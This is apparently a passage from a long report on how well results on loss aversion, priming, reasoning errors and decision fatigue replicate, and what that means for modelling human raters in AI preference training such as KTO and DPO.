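In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues repeated 17 of the choice problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper with 4,098 people in 19 countries. They adjusted the amounts to local incomes and, as in the original study, used imaginary money. Across all countries, 94% of the problems replicated, as did 12 of 13 contrasts between pairs of problems. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The reflection effect, in which people who avoid risk when choosing between gains take risks to avoid losses, was the least reliable.

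By the standards of the large replication projects, this is an excellent result, and a university press release presented it as *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*. But none of the 17 problems included a mixed gamble, one that could end in either a gain or a loss, and only mixed gambles can reveal λ, as Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) explain in the working paper *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000. λ multiplies the value of both options, so it cannot change which one is better. Ruggeri and colleagues say that their study does not answer every criticism of loss aversion.

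Loss aversion is easy to confuse with ordinary caution. Ethayarajh and colleagues illustrate loss aversion with a gamble that pays either $100 or $60, in which nobody can lose money.

### How large is λ?

The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 came from 25 graduate students answering questions about gambles with no real money at stake. The published version of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis (2024) pools 607 estimates from 150 articles and puts the average at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean lies between 1.82 and 2.10. The median reported estimate is lower, at 1.69. Estimates from unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than those from published ones, though this difference could be due to chance.

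Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, used only published experiments on mixed gambles for which they could get the raw data, and fitted the same model to all of them. The resulting 19 estimates of λ averaged 1.31, and only six showed significant loss aversion. Using a single model removes differences caused by each team fitting its own, but the result relies on few studies. Brown and colleagues include far more studies but accept each one's own way of measuring λ, and one of the most popular ways may exaggerate it.

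In that method, researchers show people a list of bets with the same possible gain and increasing losses, and record where they stop accepting. Mrkva and colleagues (2020), who argued that loss aversion is "alive and well" even for small sums, used such lists, including one that offered an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. No loss on that list is larger than the gain, so careless answers tend to look like loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, calculate that people answering at random would have an average λ of 3.47.

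Zeif and Yechiam first gave Mrkva's tasks to 400 people online and got the same result. Only 23% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. In a second study, they used losses from $4 to $8, centered on the $6 gain, and showed the bets in random order. Of 401 people, 51% accepted the same bet, and the average λ was 0.92. Across five studies with balanced lists and 2,001 people, they found no loss aversion for small sums, slight loss aversion when losses averaged $40 (λ = 1.16), and moderate loss aversion at $100 (λ = 1.54).

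In *Acceptable losses*, Yechiam argues that the earliest studies found that people overweight very large losses but often not smaller ones, and that later authors misrepresented some of these studies as evidence for loss aversion in general. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* argues that loss aversion holds for smaller stakes too, so the role of stakes is still in dispute.

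Other critics question whether the classic demonstrations involve loss aversion at all. In the endowment effect, people who own a mug ask more for it than other people would pay. David Gal found this gap when he ran a mug experiment as a graduate student in 2003, but most participants didn't seem to care much about the mugs, he told Undark in *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). He began to suspect inertia, since people who don't care either way tend to keep what they have. Consistent with this, Zeif and Yechiam found the endowment effect in people who showed no loss aversion in gambles, and only a weak correlation between the endowment effect and loss aversion.

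In *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, Gal and Rucker (2017) argue that scientists kept believing in loss aversion as a general principle despite contrary evidence, and that researchers should study when losses matter more than gains. Simonson and Kivetz (2018) reply in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*. They reject some of Gal and Rucker's evidence but, as the title indicates, defend a loss aversion that depends on circumstances. Few in this exchange defend a constant λ for every decision.

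Newer data suggest that λ varies greatly between people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) reports three surveys of representative samples of Americans, 3,000 people in all, with real money at stake. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative average payoff. Earlier studies, mostly of students, had found that 70–90% of people were loss averse. Chapman and colleagues found loss aversion to be more common among people with high cognitive ability, which may explain why student samples show so much of it. However, Brown and colleagues found slightly higher estimates of λ in studies of the general public than in studies of students, so it is unclear whether a pool of raters would be more or less loss averse than students.

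A developer who wants to include loss aversion in a model of raters has no good default value for λ. A λ of 2.25 is higher than even the meta-analysis most favorable to loss aversion supports, and for stakes of a few dollars, a λ of 1 is at least as well supported as a λ of 2.

### A training method named after Kahneman and Tversky

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the most direct use of prospect theory in AI training. It needs only a "good" or "bad" label on a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, while direct preference optimization (DPO), the main method they compared it with, learns from preference comparisons. Neither method uses a separate reward model.

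A loss function is the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible (the word has nothing to do with losing money). For KTO, it is the average over all labeled answers of:

λ_D − λ_D × logistic(β(r − z₀)), for an answer labeled good

λ_U − λ_U × logistic(β(z₀ − r)), for an answer labeled bad

The terms are:

- r, the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer has become since training began. It is negative if the answer has become less probable.
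- z₀, the reference point, which is the average of r over the answers the AI would now give. Calculating it exactly would be slow, so the software uses a rough estimate.
- β, which sets how quickly the value levels off. It is not the rationality parameter from the Boltzmann-rational model.
- λ_D and λ_U, the weights on good ("desirable") and bad ("undesirable") answers.

Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is 1 and both weights are 1. If a good answer has become 20 times more probable, r is about 3 and the loss is 1 − logistic(0.2), or 0.45. If r rises to 31, the loss falls to 0.05, and raising r further gains little. If r is −29, the loss is 0.95, but a small change in r again barely affects it. KTO therefore mostly ignores answers labeled good that the AI finds extremely improbable. This helps if the labels are wrong, but hurts if the answers contain something difficult that the AI needs to learn.

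KTO keeps the reference point and the diminishing sensitivity to gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the power curve with a logistic one because the exponent made training unstable. They dropped probability weighting because people reading an answer don't see how probable the AI's other answers were.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also split λ into two weights and set both to 1 by default, which removes loss aversion. Even with unequal weights, KTO matches prospect theory only loosely. In the original theory, λ applies to any outcome below the reference point, whereas in KTO, λ_U applies to any answer labeled bad, whether r is above or below z₀. They point out this difference and expect the two rules to coincide only once training has pushed all good answers above the reference point and all bad ones below it.

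### Does KTO's success show that raters are loss averse?

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. With one model, it still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good examples. In 214 comparisons for each method, workers preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers from an existing dataset 72.9% of the time, and the DPO model's answers 62.1% of the time. These results do not show how KTO ranks against the methods of 2026, but researchers continued to use it. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

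Changing one part of the loss function at a time gives a better idea of why KTO works. The table shows scores on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard), all with the same starting model and data.

| Version | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| KTO with default settings | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Reference point removed | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Value levels off for gains but not for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 |
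| Value is a straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Bad answers weigh twice as much as good ones | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Good answers weigh twice as much as bad ones | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| DPO, for comparison | 40.0 | 44.1 |

The setting in the fifth row most resembles a loss-averse rater, since its ratio of 2 is close to Brown and colleagues' average. It did worse than the default on both tests, much worse on reasoning, but slightly better on a separate programming test. When the data contain different numbers of good and bad answers, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total influence of the bad ones. A person described by these settings would weigh gains and losses equally or care slightly more about gains.

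The labels behind the table came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated feedback, which is another reason not to draw conclusions about human raters. Good scores in the table cannot show that KTO has captured a bias in human judgment unless the AI had the same bias.

Ethayarajh and colleagues claim more broadly that KTO, DPO and some other methods, which they call "human-aware", work partly because they reflect human biases. To qualify as human-aware, a method needs a reference point and a value that never falls as r rises, but it doesn't need loss aversion. In their comparison of four methods, the two that qualified did significantly better only on models with at least 13 billion parameters. The four methods differ in many ways besides their resemblance to prospect theory, so the comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

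*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* also offers an explanation that does not depend on psychology, which is that KTO tolerates the noise and contradictions in real feedback well. Suppose most raters prefer answer A to answer B and a minority prefer B. The paper proves that DPO can, in the worst case, end up more likely to produce B, while each step of KTO shifts the odds towards A. The proof for KTO assumes loss neutrality, meaning that the two weights are equal.

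If loss aversion turned out to be entirely false, the default version of KTO would lose nothing but part of its motivation. The finding would undermine only a developer's choice to set λ_U to 2.25 times λ_D because people supposedly weigh losses that much more than gains. Developers can have other reasons to give bad answers more weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest doing so for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding harm matters more than producing excellent answers. A developer can make that decision about what the AI should do without any theory of raters.

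### What could a rater lose?

Unlike a gambler, a rater who picks the worse of two answers usually loses nothing they already had. Loss aversion could affect the choice only if the rater judged each answer against a reference point, most obviously the other answer.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 2 units on detail, and B is better by 1.5 on tone. A rater who weighs gains and losses equally prefers A. Now suppose λ is 2.25 and the rater treats the answer they read first as the one they already have. If they read B first, switching to A gains 2 and loses 1.5 × 2.25, or about 3.4, so they stay with B. If they read A first, switching to B gains 1.5 and loses 2 × 2.25, or 4.5, so they stay with A. If λ is 1.31, the rater picks A in either order, though only narrowly when they read B first.

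Loss aversion of this kind would therefore show up as a preference for the first answer. Random ordering would stop this preference from favoring B, just as it would for a preference for one side of the screen. But A and B would each win about half the time, so the reward model would learn nothing from the pair. Inertia would also make raters prefer the first answer, so finding that preference would not prove that they are loss averse.

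A sense of loss is more plausible when people already own the text. Someone who rates an AI's edits to their own essay may resent a deleted sentence more than they welcome an equally good new one. Developers who train models on users' reactions to such edits therefore have more reason to test for loss aversion than those who pay raters to compare two unfamiliar answers.

Raters can also lose pay, the loss Draws and colleagues warn about in their checklist, and that risk could affect how carefully they work. In *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026), a field experiment in higher education, students did better throughout the semester when the scoring emphasized losses instead of gains. If raters respond the same way, deducting points for mistakes might reduce random error. But the sum at stake in a single comparison is probably small, in the range where Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion.

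Raters may well punish a false statement more than they reward a true one. This can be sound judgment even though it resembles loss aversion, since one wrong dose in a page of medical advice may do more harm than several correct facts do good. Researchers can compare a $100 loss with a $100 gain, but to calculate λ for chatbot answers, they would need to establish that a flaw and a merit are equally large, and there is no agreed unit for measuring them. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that the value function for money is "almost certainly different" from the one people apply to text, and they leave identifying the one for text to future work.

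## Does priming hold up?

"Priming" can mean two effects with very different replication records. Semantic priming, in which reading one word helps people recognize a related word faster, is small but highly reliable. Social priming, in which an incidental cue changes people's attitudes or behavior, has failed in almost every independent replication. Alignment researchers who warn about priming often don't make clear which effect they mean, and most things that might "prime" a rater, such as instructions and examples, are not examples of either one.

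### Faster by 31 milliseconds

Researchers often measure semantic priming with a lexical decision task. Strings of letters appear on a screen, and people press a key to say whether each one is a real word. They recognize "cat" faster after "dog" than after "bus". The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so reading one word partly activates related ones.

The largest test comes from Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*. A journal accepted their plan before they collected any data, and they analyzed results from 25,163 people in 19 languages. On average, people responded 31 milliseconds faster when the previous word was related, a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. The effect appeared in every language and ranged only from 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations.

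As with anchoring, the priming effect is dependable on average but is a poor measure of individuals. When Buchanan and colleagues split each person's trials in half, the amount of priming in one half was almost unrelated to the amount in the other (a reliability of 0.08).

None of this gives us a reason to expect priming to change ratings. A rater who recognizes the word "doctor" a thirtieth of a second sooner still has to read both answers and decide which is better.

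### From words to behavior

In social priming, a cue has to bring a concept to mind, and that concept then has to change what the person thinks or does. Evidence for semantic priming supports only the first step. In a 1996 experiment by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, people who unscrambled sentences containing words associated with old age walked more slowly afterwards. In a 1998 study, people primed with the word "professor" did 13% better on a trivia test than people primed with "soccer hooligans".

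The Many Labs projects tested several cues of this kind. The table also includes a hard-to-read font, which is an incidental feature of the page, though not a prime in the usual sense.

| Cue | What it was supposed to change | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|---|
| American flags in photographs | Political views | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Banknotes in the background of a web page | Support for the current social system | 0.80 | −0.02 |
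| Calling people "consumers" instead of "individuals" | Trust in other people | 0.87 | 0.12 |
| Words about heat or cold | Concern about global warming | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Copying out a story about an unethical or an ethical act | Desire for cleaning products | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Reading that nature is orderly or random | Willingness to pursue a goal | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| A font that is hard to read | Performance on logic problems | 0.63 | −0.03 |

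The first two rows come from Many Labs 1. In the flag experiment, people estimated the time of day in four photographs. For one group, two of the photographs showed an American flag. Everyone then answered eight questions about issues such as abortion and gun control. In the money experiment, people filled in a form about themselves on a page with either a faint picture of $100 bills behind the text or a blurred version of it. Both original research teams supplied materials. Klein and colleagues also looked separately at the people who did each task first, in case an earlier task had interfered, and again found no effect.

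The money experiment is unusually relevant to raters because its cue was part of a web page's design. If a background full of banknotes doesn't change people's political attitudes, a logo or color scheme on a rating screen probably won't change raters' judgments.

Many Labs 2 found no moral cleansing effect. In the original study of 27 participants, those who copied out a story about sabotaging a coworker wanted cleaning products more than those who copied out a story about helping one. Among the 7,001 people in the replication, both groups gave the products an average of 3.95 out of 7. The heat-priming effect didn't replicate either. In the original experiment, MTurk workers unscrambled sentences containing words about heat or cold. Klein and colleagues wondered whether translation had weakened this cue, but the effect was also missing among the 2,939 people who took the test in English.

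Only the "consumer" label had a significant effect. People read about a water shortage and rated how much they trusted others to use less. Trust averaged 3.92 on a seven-point scale when the text called everyone "consumers" and 4.10 when it called them "individuals". In the original study, a random person from the "individuals" group had about a 73% chance of reporting more trust than a random person from the other group, compared with about 53% in the replication. This cue was less incidental than the others because the label described the people whose behavior participants had to predict, so it could equally count as a change of wording.

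### Who can reproduce social priming?

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of 49 published findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications, and only 17% produced a significant effect in the original direction. The average effect size (d) fell from 0.72 in the original studies to 0.14 in the replications, whose samples were on average about seven times as large.

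The best predictor of success was whether an author of the original study had joined the replication team.

| Replication team | Replications | Significant in the original direction | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included an original author | 18 | 12 | 0.40 |
| Independent | 52 | 0 | 0.002 |

If none of these effects existed, we would still expect one or two of the 52 independent replications to succeed by chance. None succeeded, which is unsurprising if the effects are zero but would be very surprising if they were anywhere near their published size.

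One explanation for the difference is that the original authors know how to produce a delicate effect. Mac Giolla and colleagues find this hard to believe, because it would mean that all of the more than 160 researchers who took part in the independent replications lacked the skill. Another explanation is that the original authors had more reason to want a positive result and more freedom to find one. Eleven of their 12 successes were not preregistered, which doesn't prove that they tried several analyses or stopped collecting data when the results looked favorable, but means that nobody can check.

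A developer doesn't need to know which explanation is right, because if social priming appears only when an expert carefully sets up the conditions, it is unlikely to appear by accident on a rating screen.

### The case for priming

Defenders of priming research think the failed replications have received too much weight. In *Priming Effects on Behavior and Priming Behavioral Concepts* (2022), Albarracin and Dai object even to the term "social priming", which they consider a derogatory label for a loosely defined group of studies. They argue that critics choose a few old, well-known experiments by unclear criteria, fail to replicate their results, and declare the whole field irreproducible.

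Their second argument is that replicators often don't check whether the cue still works on the new participants. In 2006, Albarracín and colleagues showed that words such as "go" and "engage" made students in Florida think of action, before testing whether the words changed behavior. A team that repeated the work 13 years later used a different check, which, according to Albarracín and Dai, failed to show that the words had activated the right concepts. If so, the replication did not test whether thinking about action changes behavior.

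They also argue that small changes in context can reverse an effect. People playing a game became more cooperative after seeing the words "act nice", which they may have taken as advice. After seeing "nice act", they became less cooperative, as if they had already been nice enough.

Albarracin and Dai recommend combining all the available studies instead of repeating single experiments. They rely on a 2016 meta-analysis of 352 effects, which Weingarten, Chen and colleagues summarize in *On Priming Action*. The meta-analysis found an average d of about 0.35, with stronger effects when people valued the goal that the priming words suggested. An effect of this size almost doubles the odds that a person will perform the behavior. If half of people would do something without the prime, about 65% would do it with the prime. Albarracin and Dai overstate this increase when they say the prime makes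 a person almost twice as likely to perform the behavior.

A larger meta-analysis by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Priming Behavior*, covers 862 effects from 351 studies, some of them unpublished. The average effect size was d = 0.37. It stayed positive after several corrections for publication bias, and Dai and colleagues concluded that the effect is real.

Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that a meta-analysis of biased studies will be biased too. Statistical corrections help, but how well they work depends on unknowns such as how many researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one. Independent replications avoid the problem because replicators report the result whatever it is.

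Money priming has been studied both by meta-analysis and in a large replication, so the two can be compared. Dai and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis of 246 money-priming effects, which found an average d of 0.31. The effect was significant in published and unpublished studies, but not in preregistered ones. Many Labs 1 tested more than 6,000 people and found an effect of −0.02. In this case, at least, the average from the older literature poorly predicted the result of a new experiment.

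*Priming* (2026), a post on Replication Index, a blog critical of this research, reports a similar contrast within the 2023 meta-analysis, with an effect of about 0.02 in preregistered studies. But only three of the 224 research reports were preregistered, too few to settle the matter. The post's more useful objection is that a positive average over such varied experiments doesn't show that any particular cue works reliably.

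The independent replications covered 35 findings, and the defenders are right that skeptical researchers may have picked the ones that looked weakest. Some other form of social priming could be real. But researchers need a specific cue with a known effect to model rater error, and the defenders have not yet produced one that independent teams can reproduce. Albarracin and Dai also ask why anyone still repeats studies from 2008, before psychologists reformed their methods. Repeating them is useful for alignment research because much of priming's reputation as a powerful bias rests on experiments from that period.

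### What do alignment writers mean by priming?

Metz et al. and Draws et al. mention priming only in passing. Neither group says whether the rater is supposed to notice the cue or whether the cue is related to the task.

The controversial claim about priming is that cues influence people without their being aware of it. But visible, relevant information can change a judgment without any unconscious influence. According to Replication Index, about 84% of the effects in the 2023 meta-analysis came from primes that people could see, so some participants may have noticed the cue and responded to it deliberately.

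Many events in a rating task could attract the word "priming" although they don't depend on this claim:

- **Instructions.** If the guidelines say that flattery is a fault, raters will mark down flattering answers. The company wrote the guidelines to have this effect.
- **Examples.** A rater who has just studied a sample of dangerous medical advice may become stricter about all medical answers. The rater may have generalized too far, but from relevant information.
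- **An earlier item.** After catching an invented quotation in one answer, a rater may check the next answer more carefully. This could be unfair to the second answer, and it could also make the second rating more accurate.
- **An earlier question or score.** Question order and anchoring have their own evidence, and numbers that merely appear in the background have little or no effect.

Many Labs 1 tested a visible cue by asking participants how far they agreed with a quotation attributed to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden. Agreement was higher when the quotation was attributed to Washington (d = 0.32), an effect about ten times as large as that of the flags. This may not have been a mistake, because knowing who said something helps people work out what it means. In the original 1936 study, the quotation praised "a little rebellion", which suggests something different coming from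 Thomas Jefferson than from Lenin.

In a rating task, the closest equivalent to a prime is a label that names the company behind each answer. Raters might treat the label as a clue to quality or favor a company they like. A developer who wants neither effect can justify hiding the label without relying on a theory of priming.

The failure to replicate flag priming is therefore no evidence that instructions, examples or earlier items leave ratings unchanged. Likewise, the walking-speed experiment is no evidence that the order of items affects ratings. It would be clearer to drop the word "priming" and say what the rater saw and why it might change the rating.

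### Do incidental cues change ratings of AI output?

There is very little direct evidence on whether irrelevant cues change how people rate AI answers. A direct test would place such a cue beside the answers, vary it at random and compare the ratings. These experiments seem even rarer than those on anchoring. Kern and colleagues found shifts of about seven percentage points on labeling screens, but these came from the arrangement of the questions, which is part of the task and not an incidental cue.

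Many Labs 1 included 1,000 MTurk workers, a group similar to the people who rate model outputs. The effects of flag and money priming were close to zero overall and varied no more between samples than expected by chance, so there is no sign that online workers are especially susceptible.

The strongest reason to expect an effect comes from research on how people form impressions of others, which is similar to judging the tone of an answer. In one experiment, people who had seen words such as "rude" and "stab" judged another person as more hostile. Dai and colleagues cite a 2004 meta-analysis of this research, in which impressions moved towards the prime in 45 effects (an average d of 0.35) and away from it, by even larger amounts, in another 20. If raters responded the same way, an insulting answer might make the next one seem ruder or more polite, and a developer could not easily predict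 which. The 2004 meta-analysis did not assess publication bias, so these averages may be much too large.

As with anchors, an incidental cue would harm a reward model mainly by making raters favor one kind of answer over another. For example, a flag at the top of the screen would have to make raters more likely to pick the more conservative of two answers about taxes.

We can estimate how large such an effect might be from the independent replications that Mac Giolla and colleagues collected. Their average d has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.03. If raters were otherwise evenly divided between the two answers, a d of 0.03 would create a gap of about 1.5 percentage points between raters who saw the flag and those who did not. A researcher would need more than 15,000 independent choices in each group to have a good chance of detecting it.

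## Do reasoning errors hold up, and do haste and tiredness cause them?

Large replications confirm several famous reasoning errors, though an error may appear with one problem and not with a similar one. The evidence that haste or tiredness causes these errors is much weaker. Two multi-lab tests of ego depletion, a theory of mental exhaustion, found effects close to zero, and a large study of nurses found no sign that a long shift changed their judgments. People who rate search results give different scores at different hours, but the cause is uncertain.

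If haste or tiredness causes raters' reasoning errors, a company can improve its data with slower work and shorter shifts. But a rested and unhurried rater will probably make the same mistake if the problem itself is misleading.

### Linda, James and the word "and"

When people see both options in the Linda problem together, about 85% wrongly judge "feminist bank teller" more likely than "bank teller", according to the original figures in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*.

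The main objection is that the wording is ambiguous. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* explains that the conjunction rule uses "probability" and "and" in their mathematical senses. In everyday speech, "bank tellers and feminists" can also mean everyone who is either one, just as "doctors and nurses" does. That group is larger than the group of bank tellers, so a higher answer would be correct on this reading.

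Kahneman and one of his critics, Ralph Hertwig, tested this objection in 2001, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Their three experiments gave mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the work with 1,032 MTurk participants. They asked how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description, and each participant saw only one description. The average answer was 9.9 for "bank tellers" and 18.8 for "bank tellers and feminists". It was 19.6 for "bank tellers and are feminists", an awkward wording that Hertwig had expected to remove the error. The effect size (d) was about 0.5 with either wording, so the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the result.

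The other character in the study, James, is the rebellious son of a musician and a painter. Participants estimated that 18.4 of 100 people like James were Republicans and that 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, so they correctly gave the combination the lower number. Perhaps the error appears only when the added detail fits the description very well. Participants thought 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists.

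*On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that people made fewer errors than in the original study when they had a mild incentive, and far fewer when they could consult each other, especially in groups of three. Discussion can sometimes remove an error that most voters share, which collecting more separate votes can't do.

Raters seldom face a question like the one about Linda. Preferring the more detailed of two answers is not a conjunction fallacy, because detail can be useful. A rater would commit the fallacy by judging the longer answer more likely to be entirely correct when it only adds claims to the shorter one. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with two claims has about a 90% chance of being entirely correct, and an answer with ten claims has about a 60% chance.

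### Do people ignore base rates or rely on them too much?

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 5% of the references in AI answers are invented, and 80% of invented references and 20% of real ones have odd-looking titles. Out of 1,000 references, 40 invented ones and 190 real ones would have odd-looking titles, so a reference with an odd-looking title has about a 17% chance of being invented. A rater who ignores how rare invented references are might put the chance at 80%.

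Neither Many Labs 1 nor Many Labs 2 tested this error, and the results of older experiments conflict even on its direction. In *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) attribute the conflict partly to a change in method. In the 1960s, the psychologist Ward Edwards and colleagues asked people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and 30% blue and the other the reverse. The experimenter picked a bag at random and showed 12 chips from it, one at a time. After each chip, participants estimated the probability that the bag was the mostly red one.

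After someone draws eight red chips and four blue ones, the correct answer is 97%. Participants typically adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, as if they gave too much weight to the starting odds. Kahneman and Tversky then turned the task into a short written problem with a single answer. They concluded that people give the starting odds, or base rates, too little weight and are "not Bayesian at all", meaning that they don't combine evidence with base rates as probability theory requires.

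Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments and found that written descriptions dominated the research after 1974. Edwards's participants could make hundreds of estimates, and they learned after each round which bag the chips had come from. People who read a single problem have no chance to learn. Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that the shift to written descriptions strongly shaped the view of human reasoning as error-prone.

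Their evidence is a history of methods, so it can't show how much of the disagreement the change explains, and they expect there were other causes. Experience doesn't always prevent the error either. *Base-rate neglect based on base-rates in experience-based contingency learning* reports base-rate neglect in tasks where people learn from repeated trials.

Lejarraga and Hertwig mention random error as another likely cause. If the correct answer is 97%, a careless guess can be far too low but only slightly too high, so the average guess is too low and people seem to rely too much on the starting odds. If the correct answer is 17%, as with the odd-looking reference, careless guesses tend to be too high and people seem to neglect the base rate. Anyone who measures raters' errors on a scale with fixed ends could therefore mistake carelessness for a bias.

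### Dice and football tickets

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that independent chance events affect one another, for example that black is due after a run of red at roulette. Many Labs 1 tested a backward-looking version, in which reading that a man in a casino rolled three sixes makes people think he has been rolling dice for longer. This is a fallacy because one roll gives no information about how many came before it. Klein and colleagues found an effect close to the original.

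In the sunk-cost experiment, people imagined having a ticket to an important football game on a freezing day. They said they were slightly more likely to go if they had paid for the ticket than if it had been free, although going would not get the money back. The original result was not quite significant. In the replication, which had 6,330 people, the effect was clearly real but small, and it was significant in only half of the samples.

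| Error | Original d | Replication d |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction fallacy, Linda | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Conjunction fallacy, James | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| Gambler's fallacy, looking backward | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Sunk costs | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Neither of the Many Labs experiments closely resembles rating. A rater might expect a bad answer after several good ones, but the dice experiment did not test predictions about what comes next. Sunk costs seem more relevant to developers, as Critch suggested in 2018, since a team may be reluctant to abandon a system after months of work, while a rater may have spent only ten minutes reading an answer.

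### What can practice teach a rater?

Practice is more likely to help raters with tasks that have an answer key, such as checking references, than with comparing two answers for tone or helpfulness. Professional raters make thousands of judgments, so they resemble Edwards's participants more than they resemble someone reading about Linda for the first time. But Edwards's participants found out which bag it was, while a rater judging tone or helpfulness usually never learns which choice was right, and there may be no right choice.

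Some companies do give raters feedback. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) describes how Microsoft employs people to rate Bing search results. Those who scored web pages had to read tens of pages of guidelines and pass a test, and the company regularly compared their scores with those of other raters and specialist auditors. Such feedback can correct a rater's individual habits, but the rater will also learn any error that the auditors share.

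The same study offers weak evidence that experience can shrink a bias. One thousand untrained raters compared two pages of search results that were identical except that one had a neon green background, which made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. Among experienced raters who compared about 5,000 ordinary pairs, being on the left raised a page's share by only about 2%. Thomas and colleagues attribute the difference to the raters, but the pages differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of experience.

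### Would slower raters be sounder?

According to a popular account of reasoning errors, people first reach an answer through fast, intuitive thinking, and they go wrong when they are too hurried, tired or comfortable to check it with slow, deliberate thinking. If this is right, anything that makes people slow down should reduce their errors.

In Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues found that a hard-to-read font did not improve performance on logic problems, although the effort of reading was supposed to make people think more carefully. Making rating screens awkward on purpose is therefore unlikely to produce better judgments. Röseler and colleagues found that time limits did not strengthen anchoring in their studies. More time may still help in some cases, and raters need enough of it to read both answers.

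Ego depletion is a theory about tiredness, and its best-known version treats willpower as a muscle that weakens with use. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual experiment. One group does a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color, while the other group does an easier version. Both groups then do a second self-control task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on it.

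Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their meta-analysis put the ego depletion effect at 0.62, but that another team's correction for bias reduced it almost to zero. They then led a replication with 2,141 people at 23 laboratories, which found an effect of 0.04. In 2021, Vohs and colleagues tested the theory again with about 3,500 people at 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* reports no ego depletion in data from a third Many Labs project.

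Defenders of the ego-depletion effect blame the tasks used to test it. In the 2016 replication, the tiring task was to cross out the letter "e" according to complicated rules. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, points out that in the original version people first got used to crossing out every "e" and then had to resist the habit. The original text was also hard to read. The replication kept only the complicated rules, so it may not have tired anyone's self-control. Englert and Bertrams likewise argue that the 2021 test does not settle the question.

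Some version of the theory might be correct, but dozens of laboratories could not reliably produce the effect, so it is a poor basis for a model of rater error. The experiments also last minutes, while raters may work for hours, which makes evidence from real jobs more relevant.

### Nurses at the end of a shift

Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions makes later ones worse. A famous study found that judges granted parole more often in the morning and after food breaks, but critics replied that the effect was probably exaggerated.

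Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, ran one of the most careful tests of decision fatigue. They used records of 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where nurses rate how urgently each caller needs care. A journal accepted their plan before they saw the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings, to be safe, and would more often give their own usual rating for that type of complaint.

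The main comparison used the afternoon hours when two shifts overlap. Morning-shift nurses had been working for about six and a half hours and afternoon-shift nurses for just over half an hour, but both took calls from the same queue in a nearly random order. The morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher, with a plausible range from about zero to 0.10. The morning nurses were also about as likely as the afternoon nurses to give their usual rating. A comparison of calls before and after breaks showed small differences opposite to the prediction.

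Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think the share rose because different people call at night, when ordinary clinics are closed. A less careful analysis would have attributed the rise to decision fatigue.

Many studies still use the time of day as a measure of tiredness. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 doctors and found signs that they ordered fewer tests later on. Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians*, looked for changes over the workday in a database of two million medical encounters. A larger database makes an estimate more precise, but morning and evening patients may still differ.

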